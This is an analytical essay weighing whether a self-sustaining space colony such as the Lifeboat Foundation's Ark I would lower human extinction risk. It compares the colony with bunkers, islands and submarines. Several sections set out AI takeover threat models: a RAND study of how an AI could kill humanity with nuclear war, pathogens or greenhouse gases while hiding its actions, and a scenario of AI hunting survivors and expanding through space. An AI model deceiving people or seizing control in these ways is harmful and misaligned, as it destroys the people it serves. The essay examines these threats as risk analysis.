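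The two can be reconciled. If AI regularly destroyed its makers and then spread between the stars, astronomers might expect to see the machines. Garrett allows for disasters that destroy both AI and its makers, such as a nuclear war that AI sets off, and a colony could outlive an AI that died this way. But the absence of visible machines is weak evidence for a refuge. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* suggests that machines might expand quietly, and that an AI could take over a whole solar system without anyone noticing from another star.

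### Which AI catastrophes a refuge could survive

"AI catastrophe" covers several different disasters. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, led a team that tested the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, even if it tried. He described the results in a 2025 Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team examined three methods AI might use.

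The team expected some people to survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The weapons could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pandemics were a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer puts the minimum for recovery at a few thousand. But the team thought a combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached. The AI would then have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

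The third method was to heat the planet with industrial greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons could make all of Earth uninhabitable, although ordinary carbon emissions would not cause extinction. These gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so this is one of the few cases in which a self-sustaining colony might survive after a bunker eventually failed.

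Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last of these to kill the remaining survivors. An AI that met all four conditions would look for survivors in a refuge.

So p and q tend to rise together. An AI too weak or too indifferent to reach Mars will often leave survivors on Earth as well, while one that can find every bunker and island has most of what it needs to find a colony. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the AI kills most people with biological weapons, sends drones after survivors in bunkers and submarines, and then spreads through the solar system. The scenario is fiction and not evidence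 that this will happen, but Ark I would be no safer in it than a submarine.

A space refuge would probably offer better protection when people use AI as a tool. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pathogen might have no means of reaching a closed colony. In that case, AI would have made a disaster more likely without making it more likely to spread to the colony.

| Catastrophe | Would it kill everyone on Earth? | Would it reach a distant, self-sustaining refuge? | Help from the refuge |
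|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI to design a pandemic | Possibly, if it reached isolated communities | Probably not, with strict quarantine | Large |
| AI sets off a nuclear war | Probably not | Probably not | Small, because people on Earth would survive |
| AI ruins Earth but does not expand | Possibly | Only by radio or through AI already aboard | Large, if the colony's own systems are safe |
| Superintelligence expands into space | Very probably | Almost certainly | Close to none |

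Ark I would not be "distant" in its first orbit, and even an AI with no interest in the rest of the solar system could shoot it down there.

### The formula with a high q

Consider only misaligned AI, and suppose that nine in ten of the catastrophes that kill everyone on Earth are certain to destroy the refuge as well. The other one in ten has an even chance of doing so. Then q is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 95%. With p at 10% and r still at 50%:

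- extinction risk with the refuge programme = 10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.05) = 9.75%

The programme removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, compared with four points when q was 20%. Better engineering would barely change the result, because even if the refuge were certain to be ready, the risk would fall only to 9.5%.

All of that benefit comes from the one catastrophe in ten that might miss the refuge, and that share is a guess. If the share were half, q would be 75%, and the programme would remove 1.25 points.

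## Whether a refuge could be ready in time, and the alternatives on Earth

The earlier examples use a 50% chance (r) that a refuge is ready in time, which is hard to reconcile with the Lifeboat Foundation's own timetable. In 2002 Space N Stuff reported that the Foundation hoped to finish developing self-sustaining technology by 2018 and launch a company to put the first colony in orbit. Space N Stuff's follow-up, *Interview with Eric Klien, Part II* (2003), gave 2020 as the date for the first working colonies.

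The Lifeboat Foundation still has a three-stage roadmap, with later dates. It wants to educate the public by 2030, adapt nanotechnology for life support by 2035, and help complete the self-sustaining technologies by 2040, partly by offering prizes. In 2002 the completion date was 2018, 16 years away. It is now 2040, 14 years away. The roadmap also no longer includes the company. The Foundation now plans to encourage corporations to build colonies, and gives no date for a finished station.

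Advanced AI may arrive before a refuge is ready. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can do. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

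Neither forecast gives a date for a catastrophe. Even after AI matches people, it might take years to become able to kill everyone, and it might never try. But even on Erdil's slower timetable, full automation arrives in the year the Foundation hopes to have its technology ready, and the station would still have to be built. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this problem of timing against people who expect space settlement to end the present period of danger. People may well settle other planets eventually, but that helps only if they do it before the danger arrives.

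### Starship and the city on the Moon

The best reason to put r above zero is Starship, SpaceX's giant reusable rocket. Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth* (2026) describes its first flight to orbit, on 28 September 2026, when it released 26 satellites despite losing an engine on the way up. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX called off a plan to catch the booster at the launch pad, as Boyle (2026) reported in *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*. The launch tower did catch the upper stage for the first time, after a 22.5-hour flight, according to Aviation Week's *Starship Flight 15 Ends With First Ship Tower Catch* (2026).

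That is real progress, but Musk unveiled the rocket ten years before it reached orbit. Jones (2026) notes in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* that it must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

Musk has also shifted his focus from Mars to the Moon. According to *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, he announced in February 2026 that SpaceX would concentrate on a city on the Moon, which might take less than ten years, compared with more than 20 for one on Mars. In December he hoped to land Starship on the Moon in late 2028 and on Mars, without a crew, in five or six years. Folk (2026) reports in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* that Musk hopes to take as many as tens of thousands of people to a Moon base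 within ten years. Musk admitted that this was a rather outrageous number, since only a dozen or so people have ever been to the Moon.

The plan depends heavily on robots. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac (2026) describes lunar factories with mostly robotic workers and says NASA aims to complete a permanent lunar base with a nuclear reactor by 2032. Kovac also warns that Musk's timelines don't always hold up.

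Even if the Moon base were built on time, it would fail Musk's own test of surviving when the ships stop coming if it still depended on deliveries from Earth. It might eventually become a refuge, so it has a better chance than Ark I, which nobody is building.

### Air, shielding and height

The closest thing to a test of Ark I's ecosystem was Biosphere 2, a glass-walled complex of about three acres in the Arizona desert. In September 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside for two years. Nick D and Rob S, who started on opposite sides of the question, report in *Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) that oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to 14.5% in 16 months. Crew members struggled to climb stairs and do basic arithmetic. The builders had used soil so rich in peat and compost that bacteria multiplied in it and used up the oxygen. Staff outside then brought in liquid oxygen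 and pumped it into the building.

Engineers can fix that fault, but the worry is how many others there are. Trees inside Biosphere 2 could not hold up their own weight, because they grow strong by resisting wind and there was none. Apparently nobody had expected this. In space, the residents would have to solve such problems with whatever they had.

Size is another difficulty. Biosphere 2 had about 1,500 square metres per person, and at that ratio a single Ark I wheel of 250 people would need nearly 40 hectares. Ark I could use much less space because it doesn't need a rainforest. But a smaller ecosystem has less air and soil to absorb a mistake, so the crew would have less time to find the cause.

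Shielding is mostly a problem of weight. The designers' alternative to magnetic fields is ten tons of material over every square metre of hull. Suppose the inhabited part of each wheel is a complete ring, 45 metres deep and only one room (7.5 metres) wide:

- hull of one wheel: two faces of about 36,000 m² each, plus 12,000 m² for the rim and inner wall, or 84,000 m²
- hull of four wheels: about 336,000 m²
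- shielding: about 3.4 million tons

That is about 8,000 times the mass of the International Space Station. Launching it from Earth would take 34,000 flights at 100 tons each, roughly what SpaceX is designing Starship to carry. Musk told investors that Starship might ultimately lift ten million tons a year, and at that rate four months would be enough. The designers would rather use lunar or asteroid material, but that would require building mines first.

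The shield would also strain the structure. Ten tons resting on a square metre of the spinning rim would press on it about as hard as air does at sea level, or three times as hard as Ark I's thin air. The builders would need either a much stronger wheel or a separate shell that does not spin.

Al Globus, one of Ark I's designers, later found a way to avoid much of this. He and Joe Strout calculated that a settlement orbiting above the equator, below about 500 kilometres, might need no special shielding, which would save millions of tons. Earth's magnetic field deflects much of the radiation there, and the orbit largely avoids the South Atlantic Anomaly, a region where trapped radiation dips close to the planet. But the station would be within easy reach of missiles, lasers and visitors from Earth, so the easiest version to build has a high q.

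A station in low orbit also needs propellant to stay up. Thin air at 400 kilometres slows the International Space Station, which burns roughly seven tons of propellant a year to compensate. Klien said in 2002 that he did not want to repeat the experience of Skylab, the American station that fell to Earth in 1979, five years after its last crew left and sooner than NASA had planned. Heavy shielding would help, because drag slows a heavy station less than a light one of the same size. Globus's lighter version would lack that advantage and would depend on propellant from Earth until someone could produce it elsewhere.

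### Whether 1,000 people are enough

Doehring expects the first habitats to import their most complicated parts. Whether colonists could ever make these parts themselves depends mainly on how many of them there are. In the Lifeboat Foundation's *Supplemental FAQ*, a reader cites a NASA study for the claim that a colony needs hundreds of thousands of people to support any kind of industry. The foundation replies that the study "must have been based on out-of-date technology", and that in theory human stem cells and robots would be enough to start a colony.

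The reply that robots could do the work does not show that 1,000 people are enough, because someone would have to make and repair the robots. Their chips alone come from a supply chain that runs through dozens of countries. Nick D and Rob S quote Musk's figure of a million people for a self-sustaining city on Mars, a thousand times the population of Ark I.

Unlike survivors on Earth, people on Ark I could not fall back on simpler technology. If they lost the ability to make one kind of pump or valve, they might survive only until the spares ran out. Aaronson wrote in a comment under his 2005 letter that people have shown little interest in settling Antarctica permanently, though that would be far easier than settling space.

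### Help from the technologies people fear

Klien proposed to solve the problem of parts with early nanotechnology, which he told Space N Stuff might later also clean up a poisoned Earth. Under his plan, others would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to develop it, and the Foundation would spend ten years adapting it. The refuge therefore could not be ready until dangerous nanotechnology, one of the threats it is meant to guard against, was also close.

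AI presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Burleigh (2025), in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, quotes Hassabis as predicting that, if all goes well, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy", starting in 2030. He could be right that advanced AI would make settlement much faster, since it might design closed ecosystems, run lunar factories and supply most of the labor that a colony of 1,000 people lacks.

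But an AI able to do all that would be close to the kind of system people would want a refuge from, and it would already be running the refuge. There may be a period when AI is good enough to build a colony quickly but not yet capable enough to threaten one. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether anyone would use it to build refuges. The argument works better for other dangers, because if AI turned out to be safe, it could help build a colony that protected people from pandemics and asteroids.

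### A lower value for r

Suppose that there is a one in five chance that a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if it comes, comes after 2060, and a one in ten chance that a self-sustaining settlement exists by then. Ignoring the small chance of an earlier settlement, r is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. Both figures are guesses, and the second is for any settlement, not Ark I in particular. With p at 10% and q at 95%, as before:

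- extinction risk with the refuge programme = 10% × (1 − 0.02 × 0.05) = 9.99%

The programme lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Someone who trusts Musk's schedule and Erdil's might set r at 20%, which would lower the risk to 9.9%. For dangers that would probably miss the refuge, with q at 20%, an r of 2% lowers the risk from 10% to 9.84%. The late start therefore weakens the case for a refuge against every danger, not only AI, which is the worst case.

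### Bunkers, islands and submarines

Refuges on Earth are much closer to ready than refuges in space. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead argued that purpose-built refuges would add less than their supporters expect, because bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra were more favourable to building refuges in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015). They wanted refuges that could keep going without help from Earth's surface, where most catastrophes do their damage, and considered sites underground, underwater and in space.

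| Refuge | State in 2026 | Most useful against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote islands | Millions of residents, with farms and schools | Pandemics; distant nuclear war | Open to anything that spreads through the air or sea |
| Submarines | At sea now, with crews of 100 or more | Sudden disasters | Food for only about three months |
| Bunkers | Many built, few with supplies for years | Fallout; pandemics; failed harvests | Dependence on stores |
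| Ark I | Drawings | Grey goo; loss of the planet | Not built, and dependent on Earth for parts |

New Zealand partly tested the idea of an island refuge when it closed its borders in March 2020 and kept COVID-19 out for most of the next 18 months. A deadlier virus would be a harder test, though people would have stronger reasons to keep the border shut.

Nick D and Rob S compare the costs of refuges on Earth and Mars. On Earth, one billion dollars would pay for a building the size of the world's largest office block, with room for 4,000 families (16,000 people). That is $250,000 per family, not including farms or a power supply. For Mars, they scale Musk's estimate of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a million people down to 16,000 and get $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone. This comparison favors Mars, because if a self-sustaining city needs a million people, a city of 16,000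 could not sustain itself.

The writer who had argued for space conceded that people should build refuges on Earth first. The one remaining argument for space was that a government could easily close a bunker if it lost interest, whereas bringing colonists home from Mars would cost billions. That may be true of Mars, but a station 400 kilometres up with a fleet of passenger craft would be nearly as easy to abandon as a bunker.

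They also made two exceptions, rogue AI and grey goo, which they thought a space colony might survive and a bunker would not. The exception for AI is weak, because an AI that hunted down people in bunkers could probably reach a colony too.

Grey goo is the stronger exception. The Lifeboat Foundation argues that life has spread through Earth's air and rock using the energy it found there, and that self-copying machines could do the same, so nowhere on the planet would be safe. It says the machines could not launch themselves into space, though a meteor strike might throw some up, so it wants colonies as far from Earth as possible. It also wants them early, while searching a passenger for stray machines is easier than searching a biosphere. These points are sensible if grey goo is possible, but they make the case for Ark I over a bunker depend largely on a danger that nobody has shown to be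 possible. The argument for distance also counts against Ark I's first orbit.

Refuges on Earth lower p in the formula, because p covers only catastrophes that leave no survivors on Earth. If better bunkers and island stockpiles saved someone in one of every hundred such catastrophes, p would fall from 10% to 9.9%, which is ten times the benefit of the space programme in the example above. They might save people less often than that against a superintelligent AI.

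### Whether a refuge could raise the risk

Klien told Space N Stuff in 2003 that "we have nothing to lose by trying". Aaronson disagreed, and in his letter he imagined how a precaution might backfire. The ark might reveal humanity to hostile aliens whose warships only grey goo could destroy, when people had already banned grey goo as a precaution. He didn't think this likely, but he had no idea whether it was less likely than the Foundation's own scenarios.

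The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns of a less fanciful danger. As Roy (2020) explains in *Dark Skies*, a review of Deudney's book of the same name, anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Deudney also expects space settlements to be so fragile that their governments might have to watch everyone closely, and thinks they could go to war with one another or with Earth. Roy, an engineer who favours expansion into space, replies that people will develop AI and nanotechnology whether or not they settle space, and that isolated laboratories there might make such work safer. He has no answer to the asteroid problem, and says supporters of expansion need one.

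Ark I would add slightly to that problem. If its 3.4 million tons of shielding came from a single asteroid, the asteroid would be roughly 140 metres across, big enough to devastate a region but far too small to kill everyone. The ability to move asteroids is the larger concern. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2019) gives the traditional estimate for an asteroid that causes human extinction as about one in 100 million a year. Even a small chance of someone deliberately steering a large asteroid at Earth could exceed that.

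In *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018), Phil Torres argues more broadly that as people spread between the stars, evolution and technology would turn them into different species that could not understand or trust each other. Each would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see those arms as a threat. A common government could not keep order because messages would take too long to arrive. A message from Earth to the planet Gliese 581 d, for example, takes 20 years. Deterrence would fail too, because with so many species a victim might not know which one had attacked.

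Ćirković's reply to Torres is convincing for settlements near Earth. He objects that Torres treats the solar system and the galaxy as the same case. Messages between planets take only minutes or hours. He also calls the idea that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict "unsupported, counterintuitive, and, frankly, naïve". His claim that natural disasters will eventually end humanity if it stays on Earth is reasonable too, but it concerns a far longer period than the race with AI.

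The last warning comes from an essay about the lifeboat metaphor on the Lifeboat Foundation's own website. It argues that when evacuation becomes the main story, "Repair feels pointless", and that people should concentrate on repairing the ship while it is still afloat. The essay offers no evidence that plans for space colonies have had this effect. Most people would have no place on Ark I and so no reason to relax. The effect would matter more among people who expected a place. Klien planned to sell some places and award others through scholarships and a lottery with tickets at about a dollar. A few of the people who bought places might be people whose decisions affect p, such as the heads of AI companies.

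With r at 2% and q at 95%, the programme's whole benefit disappears if it raises p from 10% to 10.01%, whether through complacency or by drawing money and talent away from prevention. But Jacques Du Pasquier hoped in 2002 that a space ark would alert people to the dangers. If the publicity lowered p from 10% to 9.99%, it would do as much good as the station itself.
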